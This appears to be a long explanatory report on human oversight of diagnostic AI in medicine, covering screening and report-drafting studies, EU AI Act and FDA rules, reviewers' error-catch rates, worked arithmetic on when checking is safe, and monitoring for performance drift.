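The risk depended heavily on the type of image. Nine of the 11 cancers were in women who had tomosynthesis, which takes X-rays from several angles and builds a layered picture of the breast. That is roughly one missed cancer per 1,000 cleared tomosynthesis cases and one per 5,400 cleared mammograms. The mammogram figure is based on only two cancers, but it is close to the German results. A hospital that had checked the software on ordinary mammograms could badly misjudge its safety with tomosynthesis.

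The strategy with AI missed 24 cancers that the standard strategy found, but only 11 of them were missed because they went unread. Two radiologists read each of the other 13 with the software's help and did not recall the woman, although radiologists without it did. The software may have misled them, but two pairs of radiologists will also disagree about some cases without AI. The strategy with AI also found 54 cancers that standard reading missed.

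The trial can't show how many cancers both strategies missed, nor can it show that every kind of cancer is equally likely to be missed. In the German third-reader study, which used the same software, four of the 115 cancers had scores of 7 or below, the range that the Spanish trial left unread. Three of the four were triple-negative. A programme that judged the software only by the number of cancers it missed would overlook which types they were.

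Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues, who ran the Spanish trial, say that a programme without human review of these cases would need automatic image-quality checks and continuous monitoring of the software's performance (Radiology Business, *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*). People would still oversee the software, but they would look for malfunctions instead of individual errors.

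Screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, can be done without a specialist reading any of the cases. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial of 900 people with diabetes in which software made the diagnosis with no specialist reviewing it at the time. The software detected 87.2% of people with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it, which met the targets set with the US Food and Drug Administration. These figures measure only the software's performance, since there was no human check. An eye specialist who later examines a flagged patient can correct a false finding, but the roughly one in eight people with the disease whom the software misses would usually have to wait for another examination.

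### Editing and signing a drafted report

When an AI drafts the report, the radiologist's job looks much more like checking. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting*, Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) evaluated MAIRA-X, a model that Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic trained on 2.4 million chest X-ray examinations. It describes signs of disease and the position of tubes and catheters, which can injure a patient if misplaced. Nine radiologists reviewed AI-written and original reports without knowing which was which. Each of 600 examinations went to three of them, and the results cover the 561 with complete reviews.

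| | AI drafts | Original reports |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences free of error | 97.4% | 97.7% |
| Reports needing no changes | 79.3% | 84.6% |
| Reports with at least one omission | 12.7% | 8.0% |
| Reports with a critical error | 4.6% | 3.0% |
| Reports with a critical error, after a second review | 3.1% | 1.2% |

The first row shows only a small gap between the drafts and the originals, but most sentences in a chest X-ray report are routine, and a percentage of sentences is a poor measure of what a report left out. The gap is clearer for critical errors, which could affect the patient's care. In the second review, the three most senior radiologists re-examined every report that anyone had marked as having a critical error and decided by majority. By their judgement, the AI drafts were about two and a half times as likely as the originals to contain one.

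Even if the two sets of reports had been equally good, this would not show that reviewers catch the errors that remain, because the evaluation compared radiologists' finished reports with drafts that no one had yet edited for use. A radiologist's review is supposed to improve a draft, but whether it does depends on how many errors the radiologist catches. To bring critical errors down from 3.1% to 1.2%, radiologists would have to catch and correct about 61% of them without adding any of their own. If they caught only a third, as physicians checking drafted messages did at best in the experiment by Biro and colleagues, about 2.1% of signed reports would still have a critical error.

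The reviewers' disagreements are another reason for caution. The three reviewers were radiologists whose whole task was to look for mistakes, yet more than 80% of the errors they flagged were flagged by only one of them. If every flag marked a real error and all errors were equally easy to see, each reviewer would have caught only about one error in five. The true figure is probably higher, because some flags reflected personal preference. Sharma and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in reporting style and in how readily people flag errors.

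The reviewers also didn't know which reports an AI had written. A radiologist in a hospital would know, and might approve a fluent draft too soon. Sharma and colleagues say they did not measure this automation bias, or whether reviewing a draft is faster than dictating a report. They advise radiologists to verify every reported tube and catheter position on the image, because the model was weak at recognising misplaced ones. For that part of the report, the radiologist would redo the task, and the draft would mainly save typing.

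### Reviewing an AI's consultation

Some AI systems now interview patients and propose diagnoses, which leaves physicians to supervise the conversation or review it later. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients at a Boston clinic had a text conversation with AMIE, a Google system, up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched each conversation live and could stop it. The clinician who later saw the patient received the transcript and AMIE's list of possible diagnoses.

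The supervisors never had to stop a conversation, but with 100 patients, the true rate of stops could be as high as about 3.6%. The clinic had already excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health problems. The supervisors were watching for danger and distress, not grading the diagnoses. They could correct smaller errors by talking with the patient afterwards, so conversations they didn't stop could still have contained errors.

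AMIE's list included the final diagnosis for 90% of patients, and independent evaluators rated its lists about as highly as the clinicians'. The clinicians had AMIE's list before they saw the patient, so their diagnoses are not an unaided baseline for comparing AI with human doctors. Each clinician also went on to do a full consultation, so their diagnoses don't show how well clinicians can check an AI from a transcript.

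Live supervision also takes a lot of physicians' time. With Mo, a chat service from the health company Alan, a doctor has to rate every reply within 15 minutes. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tried to avoid this with a version of AMIE that takes the patient's history but is not supposed to give medical advice. It then writes up the case, with a proposed diagnosis, a plan and a message to the patient. A physician later reviews and edits this, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

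Vedadi and colleagues tested the arrangement with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. Early-career physicians, and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, did the same job as the AI under the same rules. The AI's first-choice diagnosis was right in 82% of scenarios, compared with 53% for the physicians and 63% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison probably underestimates the clinicians, who don't normally work this way. Reviewing the AI's work took about 40% less time than a physician's full consultation by text had taken in an earlier study.

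Unusually, the researchers also compared the quality of the diagnoses before and after the reviewing physician edited them. The edits improved the AI's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. They improved the early-career physicians' diagnoses in 12 scenarios and those of the nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 10. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or the AI had written what they were checking.

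The combined system did well mainly because the AI had done well, and the human check seems to have made the diagnostic results worse. Part of the reason must be that better work contains fewer errors to fix and more correct material that a reviewer could damage, as expected from the arithmetic of false objections. Some of the harm may also be less serious than it sounds, because the reviewers often shortened the AI's wordy notes, for example by deleting its reasons for the diagnosis, and evaluators could have marked the notes down for that. Even so, the evaluators approved of the final decision in only half of the AI's cases, and their most common complaint was that the reviewer had not edited the notes appropriately.

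A reviewer working from a transcript also can't see what the AI failed to ask. Each scenario had ten warning signs that examiners thought a good interview should cover. The AI covered 64% of them, more than either group of clinicians did, but the rest were missing from the record. A physician who noticed the gap could ask for a follow-up consultation, but a physician might not notice it when checking only whether the diagnosis fitted the transcript.

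## What do regulators require of the reviewing clinician?

A rule that clinicians must review AI outputs could require them to approve each one, to be able to notice when it is wrong, or to reach their own conclusion. Under EU rules due to apply to medical devices from 2028, hospitals will have to assign the review to competent people who can notice errors and act on them, but those people won't have to do an independent reading. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a test based on "independent review", but it doesn't cover software that reads images.

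### What does the EU's AI Act require?

Article 14 of the AI Act requires manufacturers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include AI medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale, and diagnostic software usually needs such an assessment. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists what the overseer must be able to do.

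| The overseer must be able to | For example, with software that looks for brain bleeds |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance | Know that it tends to miss small bleeds, and notice if it suddenly flags twice as many patients |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that a "clear" verdict can make a search less careful |
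| Interpret the output correctly | Know what a suspicion score of 60 means |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system at all | Report a bleed on a scan that the software cleared |
| Intervene in the system or stop it safely | Switch it off after a faulty update |

The monitoring duty in the first row applies more naturally to a malfunction than to a single missed bleed. But the power to override implies that the overseer should also notice individual errors, since they need to notice an error to correct it.

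Nothing in the list requires an independent reading. Article 14 comes closer to requiring one for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. There is no equivalent rule for diagnoses.

Article 14 also requires the manufacturer to make oversight possible, but doesn't require the doctor to carry it out. A radiologist who approved every verdict without looking at the scan might break other rules, but not this one. A manufacturer could probably meet the requirement about automation bias with warnings and training, but these may not prevent the bias. In the Pakistani trial, physicians trained to use AI critically still often made mistakes when its advice was wrong.

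Overriding the AI can do harm too. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) describes a European Parliament proposal, made while the Act was still a draft, that people should not interfere with a system if doing so would increase risks or worsen its performance. The final article has no such exception, which would have been hard to apply because a reviewer rarely knows beforehand whether an override will help. Without it, however, overseers must be able to reverse any output, and no standard exists for how often those reversals should be correct.

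Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, hospitals have their own duties as "deployers" of the software. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and stop using it if they have reason to think it presents a risk. They must immediately report any serious incident to the manufacturer and then to the authorities.

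A hospital therefore can't comply by assigning the checking to someone who lacks training or authority. But Article 26 doesn't define the necessary competence, so it doesn't settle whether a radiographer could do the checking. "Support" could reasonably include enough time, but no minimum time is set, and hospitals remain free to organise their own staff.

### Can a human reviewer be a formality?

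EU data protection law already limits decisions made solely by machines. Laux reports a common criticism that even nominal human involvement might be enough to avoid this rule. A group of European data protection authorities responded in 2017 that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture".

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, takes a similar view in its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). If someone accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the EDPS considers the decision equivalent to an automated one. By that reasoning, a radiologist who signs off on scans mainly because the software labelled them normal has left the decision to the software. However, the EDPS stresses that it isn't offering a legal interpretation, and it would be hard to prove why a radiologist agreed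 with the software in any particular case.

### When do the AI Act's duties start?

Articles 14 and 26 don't yet apply to medical devices. In July 2026, the EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they will apply to high-risk AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

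Even then, many tools could be exempt. The duties apply to software already on the EU market by that date only if its design later changes significantly, and the manufacturer can keep selling new copies of the unchanged version. A private clinic could therefore still be using a tool from 2027 in 2035 without either article applying. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Frequent updates could also end the exemption for many products, depending on which changes count as significant.

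The European Parliament and Council also gave the Commission until August 2027 to specify where manufacturers can be excused from parts of the Act because device law already protects patients equally well. The Commission can use this power to reduce manufacturers' duties under Article 14, but not hospitals' duties under Article 26.

Hospitals must already take measures to support "AI literacy" among staff who use AI, but since July 2026 the Act has stated explicitly that they needn't guarantee any particular level of it.

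The rules could change again before 2028. A briefing by the law firm Taylor Wessing, *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), describes a European Commission proposal to make device law the main framework for medical AI. The Council of the EU (2026) reports that the European Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027. Parliament's health committee has backed exemptions from the AI Act, according to TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing companies that opposes the exemptions.

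In July, the EU exempted machinery from the direct application of most of the AI Act. The Commission must now write the Act's design requirements, including those on oversight, into machinery law, but the list of provisions to carry over doesn't include Article 26. If medical devices were treated the same way, hospitals could lose that article's explicit duty to appoint competent overseers.

### What does "independent review" mean in the US?

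In 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions from regulation as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The FDA issued the current version on 29 January 2026, replacing one from three weeks earlier.

To qualify, software must meet four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or certain other signals, must work with medical information, and must support or give recommendations to health professionals. Fourth, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), it must be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis for the recommendations", so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

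Reviewing the basis of a recommendation is less work than an independent reading. Suppose a program recommends an antibiotic and displays the laboratory result and treatment guideline behind its choice. A doctor can check that the recommendation follows from them without working out the treatment from scratch. But if the program never considered the patient's allergy, a doctor who looked only at the displayed reasons would miss it too. According to a summary in the National Law Review, the software should also present relevant unknowns, which would help if the developer had anticipated them.

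The test for exemption depends on what the manufacturer intends the software to do, not on how doctors use it. A program can qualify even if most of its users never open the page that explains its reasoning. The FDA has also become more willing to exempt software that gives a single recommendation, according to the consultancy Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*. A doctor can approve a single recommendation with a click, without having to choose among options. The safety of exempt software therefore depends more heavily on doctors reviewing its recommendations, which they may not do.

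Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) confirms that the exemption does not cover software intended to process or analyse a medical image. A program that marks a suspected bleed on a scan therefore remains a medical device no matter how clearly it shows its reasons, even though a marked spot is one of the easier outputs to check.

Even when software counts as a medical device, a doctor doesn't necessarily have to check every result. The trial of software for diabetic eye disease used performance targets set with the FDA, and no specialist reviewed the diagnosis at the time.

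### What does a doctor risk by disagreeing?

Fear of liability can affect how doctors review an AI's output, even if the rules allow them to override it. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes a specialist who sees what looks like a harmless cyst on a patient's thyroid ultrasound, but the AI flags it as highly suspicious. If the doctor accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If the doctor overrides it, they have to document their reasons, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. If they override it and the AI turns out to be right, the delay harms the patient and the doctor may be liable.

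These burdens make the doctor less willing to object. But liability doesn't always encourage doctors to agree with the AI. When software clears a scan, a doctor who fears being blamed for a missed bleed has a reason to search more carefully or order another test. Liability may therefore push doctors towards treating patients as ill, whichever answer the AI gives.

Ignoring AI altogether could also become riskier. In *Beyond Automation*, Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026) propose the term "professional exigibility" for the question of when a validated AI tool is so established and accessible that doctors can reasonably be expected to consider it. They emphasise that the answer depends on the jurisdiction. They also argue that meaningful oversight requires competence and independence, not just a person's formal presence.

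These two expectations can conflict. A doctor needs time both to take the AI seriously and to judge independently of it. A signature on an AI-drafted report shows who approved it, but not whether they searched the image or only proofread the text. Under Sterz and colleagues' conditions for responsibility, it therefore isn't enough to establish whether the signer is to blame for a missed error.

### Is there evidence that mandatory review works?

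Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that relying on clinicians to review AI shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. In their view, this approach rests on a "fragile assumption" that people already short of time and attention can care for patients and also reliably catch the errors of complex systems. They add that much of the AI in hospitals and clinics isn't regulated as a device. For example, emergency departments often use locally developed risk scores, and primary care doctors often use general-purpose language models.

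The EDPS also argues more broadly against assuming that oversight works. Operators may have the formal authority to override a system but hesitate to use it in case the system proves right. Combining a person with a machine can also produce worse decisions than expected, because each can interfere with the other's strengths. One of its examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, used to estimate whether suspects would reoffend. Officers made the final decision but frequently followed the tool. That alone is weak evidence of a problem, since officers would also follow a tool that was usually right.

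The experiments on clinicians support the critics more directly, since reviewers often missed a large share of the AI's errors and sometimes made good output worse. But AI-supported screening did well in the MASAI trial, where radiologists still read every mammogram. The criticism is therefore most convincing where clinicians only approve the AI's answer. Articles 14 and 26 do not distinguish between approving the AI's answer and reading the whole image.

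The EDPS wants systems to provide confidence scores and explanations of their decisions. Both features had mixed results in experiments, so a regulator shouldn't assume that adding them improves oversight.

### Could someone oversee the overseers?

Laux accepts that human overseers are unreliable and suggests designing institutions to account for this. He distinguishes people who can influence a decision as it is made from people who check it afterwards, for example by auditing logs. People in either role may lack competence or have the wrong incentives. He proposes six principles for building distrust of overseers into the system: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited competence of institutions, accountability (including before courts), and transparency.

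Laux developed these mainly for public institutions, but some of them would suit hospitals. Breast screening programmes already make collective decisions when a consensus meeting decides whom to recall. But a group can share a blind spot, as may have happened in the ScreenTrustCAD meetings with flags raised only by the software. Auditors also can't tell from a log when a radiologist has agreed with software that missed a cancer.

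### Could regulators test whether review works?

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking whether an organisation complies with Article 14. In one, an auditor could use a checklist to check whether the overseer has had training, knows about overtrust and has a stop button. Such an audit is cheap, but a hospital could pass it even if its radiologists missed most of the AI's errors.

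The alternative is to watch overseers at work for a set period and measure whether they detect wrong outputs and override them correctly. This gives much better evidence, but it is expensive and requires people who know how to run such studies. The results may not apply to another hospital, and it is unclear how often to repeat the test when the software or staff change. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest starting with a checklist and adding a test when the checklist answers aren't clear enough. That may be too lenient for diagnostic software, because clear checklist answers can have little to do with how many errors the overseer catches.

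A regulator could instead ask manufacturers for test results before approving a product. Suppose it wanted good evidence that reviewers catch at least 75% of errors. A reviewer who caught 45 out of 50 would pass, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 78% to 97%. But if the software is wrong 4% of the time, the reviewer would have to check about 1,250 outputs to encounter 50 errors. Planting errors would make the test shorter but less realistic. The regulator would also have to limit how often reviewers object to correct outputs.

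No one has yet set a standard for what reviewers need to achieve. Schlicker and colleagues' two benchmarks are doing better than the AI alone and doing no worse than clinicians without AI, and the same reviewers can meet one but not the other. Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that until there is a standard, "virtually any implementation could be considered compliant". European standards bodies are working on the question, and the Commission has to issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26.

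A manufacturer's test would leave some uncertainty about how well reviewers at a particular hospital would catch errors, since they might be less experienced or have less time than the reviewers tested. But it would give the hospital a measured catch rate to compare with its own.

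## When is it safe for clinicians only to check for errors?

A hospital that has measured its reviewers' catch rate still has to decide what rate is good enough. The two benchmarks that Schlicker and colleagues propose can serve as tests of safety. Human and AI together must do better than the AI alone, which shows whether the checker contributes anything, and no worse than clinicians without AI, which shows whether patients are at least as safe as they were before the hospital adopted the AI.

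Schlicker and colleagues offer these as alternatives, and a workflow can pass one and fail the other, as happened in their heart-sound experiment.

### One checker, two verdicts

The figures in this example are invented. A hospital has 10,000 X-rays, 500 of which show disease. The AI misses 10% of those 500. A clinician who only checks the AI's output catches 20% of the cases it missed but wrongly dismisses 4% of the cases it correctly flagged. Reading without AI, the same clinician would miss 15% of the 500.

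| X-rays with disease | AI misses 10% | AI misses 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by the AI alone | 50 | 150 |
| Misses the checker catches | 10 | 30 |
| True findings the checker dismisses | 18 | 14 |
| **Missed after review** | **58** | **134** |
| Missed by an unaided reader | 75 | 75 |

In the first column, checking fails the first test, since the checker misses 58 and the AI alone would have missed only 50. It passes the second, since a clinician working without the AI would have missed 75. In the second column, checking passes the first test because the checker improves on the AI, but it fails the second because patients would have been much better off with a clinician who had never seen the AI's output.

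The assumptions are plausible. In the double-reading study, second readers dismissed 4% of the cancers that the first reader had found and caught 38% of those the first reader had missed. Clinicians probably catch a smaller share of missed cancers in ordinary work, where errors are rarer.

If *m* is the AI's miss rate, the formula for errors after review gives a final miss rate of 0.8*m* + 0.04(1 − *m*), or 0.04 + 0.76*m*. This reaches the unaided reader's 15% when *m* is about 14.5%. If *m* is any higher, the hospital would miss fewer cases with the software switched off. The clinician in the example is equally skilled in both columns, so checking is safe in the first because the AI is reliable, and someone has to notice if that reliability declines.

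### How good does the checker have to be?

The same formula gives the range of AI miss rates that pass each test. The table varies only the share of misses that the checker catches.

| Catch rate for missed disease | Review beats the AI alone if the AI misses more than | Review is no worse than an unaided reader if the AI misses at most |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16.7% | 14.5% |
| 40% | 9.1% | 19.6% |
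| 60% | 6.3% | 30.6% |

The checker who catches 20% cannot pass both tests at any AI miss rate, and fails both when the miss rate is between 14.5% and 16.7%. A checker who catches 40% passes both over a fairly wide range of miss rates. That range barely includes the original 10%, where 48 cases are missed after review, compared with 50 for the AI alone.

Before deciding whether clinicians should only check for errors, a hospital should apply the two tests to false alarms as well as missed cases. Suppose the AI also wrongly flags 950 of the 9,500 healthy patients. If the checker rejects half of those flags but raises a false alarm on 1% of the other healthy patients, about 390 fewer people face unnecessary tests than with the AI alone, but in the first column of the example the hospital would miss 8 more cases. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the disease.

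The second test also gets easier to pass as clinicians get worse at reading. If lack of practice raised their unaided miss rate from 15% to 20%, the limit on the AI's miss rate would rise from 14.5% to about 21%, even though patients would be no safer. A fair test would use clinicians' unaided miss rate from before the hospital introduced the AI, or the miss rate of similar clinicians who still read without it.

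A hospital that now gives every patient a full reading should probably insist on the second test, because failing it means that patients lose something they already have. Passing the second test but failing the first suggests that the checker is wasting time, or doing harm, on a task the software does better alone. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), the law professor Nicholson Price wants regulators eventually to evaluate medical AI as a tool that works without constant supervision by clinicians. For now, he recommends giving clinicians clear and limited roles, so that they aren't assigned oversight they are likely to fail at.

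### Can the reviewer see the error?

Clinicians can safely limit themselves to checking for errors only if the errors that matter are visible in what they have on screen. *LLM-assisted medical documentation*, a study of AI-written notes in eye care, cites the principle that "errors must be easily detectable, and their impact must be containable". It also lists errors that a reviewer could miss because they look reasonable. An AI might suggest seeing a glaucoma patient again in six months, a normal interval, when the patient doesn't reliably follow treatment and needs to come back in three. Its advice can also follow an outdated guideline or one the local hospital doesn't use.

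A reviewer could recognise the error in "review in six months" only by knowing the patient's treatment record, because the sentence looks correct on its own. The check therefore has to include the record. Similarly, a radiologist who edits a drafted report needs to see the image.

A hospital could test this condition before using a tool. It could give some of its best clinicians outputs it knows are wrong, on the same screen they would use at work, and tell them that each one contains an error. If they still can't find the errors, more vigilance won't help, and the hospital has to show them more information or give them a different task. If they can, the condition holds, but busy colleagues without the hint may not do as well. In earlier experiments, people often overlooked errors they had the means to check.

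### Why measure the catch rate locally?

Published rates at which clinicians catch AI errors vary so widely that a hospital can't assume any of them applies to its own clinicians. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) also points out that hospitals often introduce these tools to lighten the workload, but clinicians may have to check less carefully to get that benefit.

A hospital should therefore measure its own rate under ordinary working conditions. In the mammography experiment with planted cases, according to *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, radiologists missed 30% of the cancers during routine work but only 12% of the same cancers in a test session where half of the cases had cancer. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in routine work were found by all six radiologists in the test session. A hospital that relied on the test session would have expected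 fewer than half the misses that occurred in routine work.

The two settings differed in more than how common cancer was, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. For a hospital, the cause of the gap matters less than how far off its estimate would be if it measured in the wrong setting.

The hospital needs separate rates for each kind of error. It also needs the AI's current miss rate to tell whether that rate is above or below the 14.5% limit.

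### Can the reviewer act on it?

Gaube and colleagues name two preconditions for intervening. The overseer must be capable of intervening, which includes having the authority, skill and willingness to do so. The intervention must also be feasible, and effort, delay and cost can make it less feasible.

Formal authority to override an AI can be of little use if clinicians are worse off for using it, as in the thyroid case described by Toro-Tobon and colleagues. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests requiring people to document why they agree with an AI as well as why they disagree. It also says that where an organisation measures how fast people work, overriding the AI should not harm their careers.

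Requiring clinicians to give a reason every time, whether they accept or override the output, would remove the incentive to agree, but it would take time on outputs that are mostly right. At ten seconds each, writing reasons for 10,000 X-rays would take about 28 hours, and clinicians would probably start pasting in the same sentence. Asking for reasons on a random sample would take less time. Making overrides quicker to record would also help, without adding time to the other cases.

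Time may be the hardest of these resources to protect. If a hospital sets its targets by how long it takes to click "approve", anyone who opens the original scan falls behind. Targets should allow the time careful reviewers need, including for the occasional case that takes ten minutes.

### What happens when the software is off?

The power to stop an AI also depends on having another way to do its work. Suppose a check takes one minute and a full reading takes three. A department with only enough staff for checking could read a third of its X-rays on a day without the software. Its managers might keep running a tool they doubted because they couldn't handle the workload without it, whatever the policy on switching it off.

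Gaube and colleagues report that many air traffic control organisations keep a basic backup system, which does just enough for every aircraft to land safely. Similarly, if its diagnostic software fails, a hospital could read urgent scans first, postpone screening and send the rest to radiologists elsewhere. An outside firm that uses the same software would be of little help if the software itself is at fault, unless its radiologists read without it. The plan also depends on keeping clinicians in practice at reading scans unaided.

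Gaube and colleagues list, among the technical problems in head CT, an image never reaching the AI's server. If the display shows the same blank space for "nothing found" and "never analysed", a checker could mistake an unanalysed scan for a clear one. A fallback can't help that patient unless the screen distinguishes between these results.

### Do the reviewer and the AI make different mistakes?

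The unaided reader in the example finds 85% of all disease. If that reader's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, the reader would also find 85% of the cases the AI missed. But a faint or unusual sign is likely to be hard for both. In one experiment, breast screening readers working without AI found 71% of the cancers that the software had missed. Most of the throat cancers that both a pathologist and the AI missed were ones the pathologist had also missed when working alone.

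To find out why clinicians miss the AI's errors, hospitals can ask them to read a set of cases the AI is known to have missed, mixed with normal cases, without seeing its output. If clinicians find 70% of the disease unaided but catch only 20% when checking the AI, they can see the disease, and the problem is how the checking is set up. If they find only 25% unaided, a better display or more time will probably help little, because checking can catch roughly 25% at most.

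In the second situation, the reviewer needs information that the AI didn't have, such as the patient's clinical history, an earlier scan or a blood test. Agarwal and colleagues point out that full automation may not be the best choice when people have such information.

Only the first test requires the checker and the AI to make different mistakes. A checker who missed everything the AI missed could not reduce missed disease below the AI's own level, so would fail the first test. But that checker could still pass the second test if the AI were very accurate and the checker dismissed few of its true findings.

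### Which cases still need a full reading?

Counting misses gives a harmless growth the same weight as a fatal bleed. *Evaluating the pathological and clinical implications of errors* examined the abnormalities missed by software that screens colon biopsies. The software missed something abnormal on 4.4% of slides and in 7.9% of cases, but most of these errors did the patient no harm. Often the same disease showed up in a biopsy from another part of the colon, or the software had missed a low-risk polyp that doctors had already removed and that needed no further treatment.

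But software with a low miss rate can still make a few very serious misses, such as the triple-negative cancers scored as low-risk in the German third-reader study. Checking alone is therefore hard to justify where a single miss could be disastrous, unless reviewers catch nearly all of the software's misses. Clinicians should read those cases independently.

The hospital has to choose which X-rays a clinician reads independently based on what it knows beforehand, such as the patient's symptoms or the type of scan, because it can't know in advance which severe cases would be missed. Suppose the hospital in the example can identify 1,000 high-risk X-rays that contain 200 of the 500 cases of disease. A clinician reads these independently and compares the result with the AI's. For the other 9,000, a clinician only checks the AI's output for errors.

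If the clinician's and the AI's mistakes are unrelated, and the hospital always settles disagreements correctly, only about 3 of the 200 high-risk cases are missed. About 35 of the other cases are also missed, so the total is 38 instead of 58, which passes both tests with a tenth of the full readings. If the AI's miss rate rises to 30%, the total is about 89 instead of 134. That is still worse than the 75 missed in unaided reading, but the harm is much smaller and falls mostly on patients with less at stake. These are best-case figures, since real mistakes overlap and clinicians sometimes resolve disagreements incorrectly.

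### Who notices when the AI gets worse?

The checker in the example catches 10 misses in 10,000 X-rays when the AI is working well, or one in every 1,000. When the AI's miss rate triples, the checker catches three in every 1,000. Someone who reads 50 X-rays a day would go from finding a miss about once a month to finding one about every seven working days, and could easily put that down to chance. If several colleagues shared the work, each would find fewer misses, and the change would be even harder to notice.

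Gaube and colleagues therefore divide oversight into a real-time layer for dealing with individual outputs, a systemic layer for finding patterns across many cases, and a compliance layer for enforcing laws and contracts. They work through how this would apply to software that reads head CT scans.

| Layer | Who watches | What they watch | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The radiologist reporting the scan | The AI's output, the image and the patient's history | Override the output, ask for a second opinion, alert another layer |
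| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety teams and system designers | Alert rates, clusters of overrides, incident reports, processing times | Restrict or suspend the tool, have it retrained, change local procedures |
| Compliance | Compliance officers, regulators and accreditation bodies | Audit findings, reports of harm, negligence claims | Demand corrections, restrict or withdraw approval |

The layers are roles, so the same radiologist can override an output in the morning and review the month's overrides in the afternoon. The people in each role also have to pass on information. A radiologist who keeps correcting the same mistake protects the patients whose results are corrected, but unless someone collects the corrections, nobody will fix the tool or warn the next shift.

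Adding overseers can make matters worse if each assumes that another is watching. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring software, they wrote down who did what and found this risk between two official overseers. They also warn that totals can hide clinically important errors. For example, a tool could miss fewer large bleeds but more small ones while its overall miss rate stayed the same.

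The division does give the job of detecting malfunctions to those with enough data to do it. Schlicker and colleagues similarly suggest that hospitals and developers may be better able to notice problems than a physician under time pressure, because they can track changes in how common a disease is and in the mix of patients.

### How can a hospital watch for a malfunction?

Diagnostic software can become less reliable even when nobody changes it. *Recognising errors in AI implementation in radiology* (Stogiannos, Cuocolo and colleagues, 2025) lists as causes new diseases and changes in equipment, patients and the staff who use the tool. It recommends that both hospitals and vendors keep evaluating performance, but notes that vendors don't always do so. According to Stanford Medicine (2025), a report from a summit held by the medical journal JAMA calls for health systems to monitor AI with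 frameworks like those used to track the effects of drugs.

The most direct method is a local test set, a collection of cases with known diagnoses from the hospital's own patients. In an editorial quoted by Hall, the radiologist Paola Clauser recommends regularly evaluating the AI on data that represent each institution's population. She warns that even experienced radiologists might overlook a change in performance after an update to the AI or the mammography machine.

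The test set has to be large enough to detect the change that matters. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 10% to 14.5%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the hospital in the example would need about 300 X-rays with disease. Detecting a rise to 30% would take only about 25. Finding 300 by reading X-rays at random would mean reading about 6,000, so using a collection of known cases saves a lot of work.

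However, rerunning old images can reveal only changes in the software. Li and Wang describe an experiment in which Assaad and colleagues tested a model on images of the same 100 thyroid cell slides, taken with a slide scanner and with a smartphone. The model's AUC, the probability that it rates a random sample with the disease as more suspicious than a random one without it, was 0.978 for the scanner images but 0.895 for the smartphone images. A laboratory that switched from the scanner to the smartphone but kept testing on its old scanner images would not have detected this drop. The hospital therefore has to add new cases whenever its equipment or patients change.

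Audits of recent work can fill that gap. A clinician who can't see the AI's results reads a random sample of X-rays that the AI has cleared. In the example, 1,000 cleared X-rays would include about 6 with disease if the AI misses 10% of diseased cases, about 8 if it misses 14.5%, and about 17 if it misses 30%. The clinician would overlook some of these too. An audit of this size would probably reveal a severe decline but not a slight one, unless the hospital combined the results of several audits.

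*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends auditing a sample of the cases where the human agreed with the AI, to find out whether people are just approving its answers. Disagreements are easier to collect. The American College of Radiology's Assess-AI registry detects when a radiologist and the AI differ. This is useful for finding particular kinds of error, but the number of disagreements can barely change when the AI gets much worse. In the example, the checker disagrees with the AI about 589 times, including false flags, when the AI misses 10% of disease, and about 605 times when it misses 30%. The count rises by less than 3% even though the AI's miss rate triples, because the checker accepts most of the new misses.

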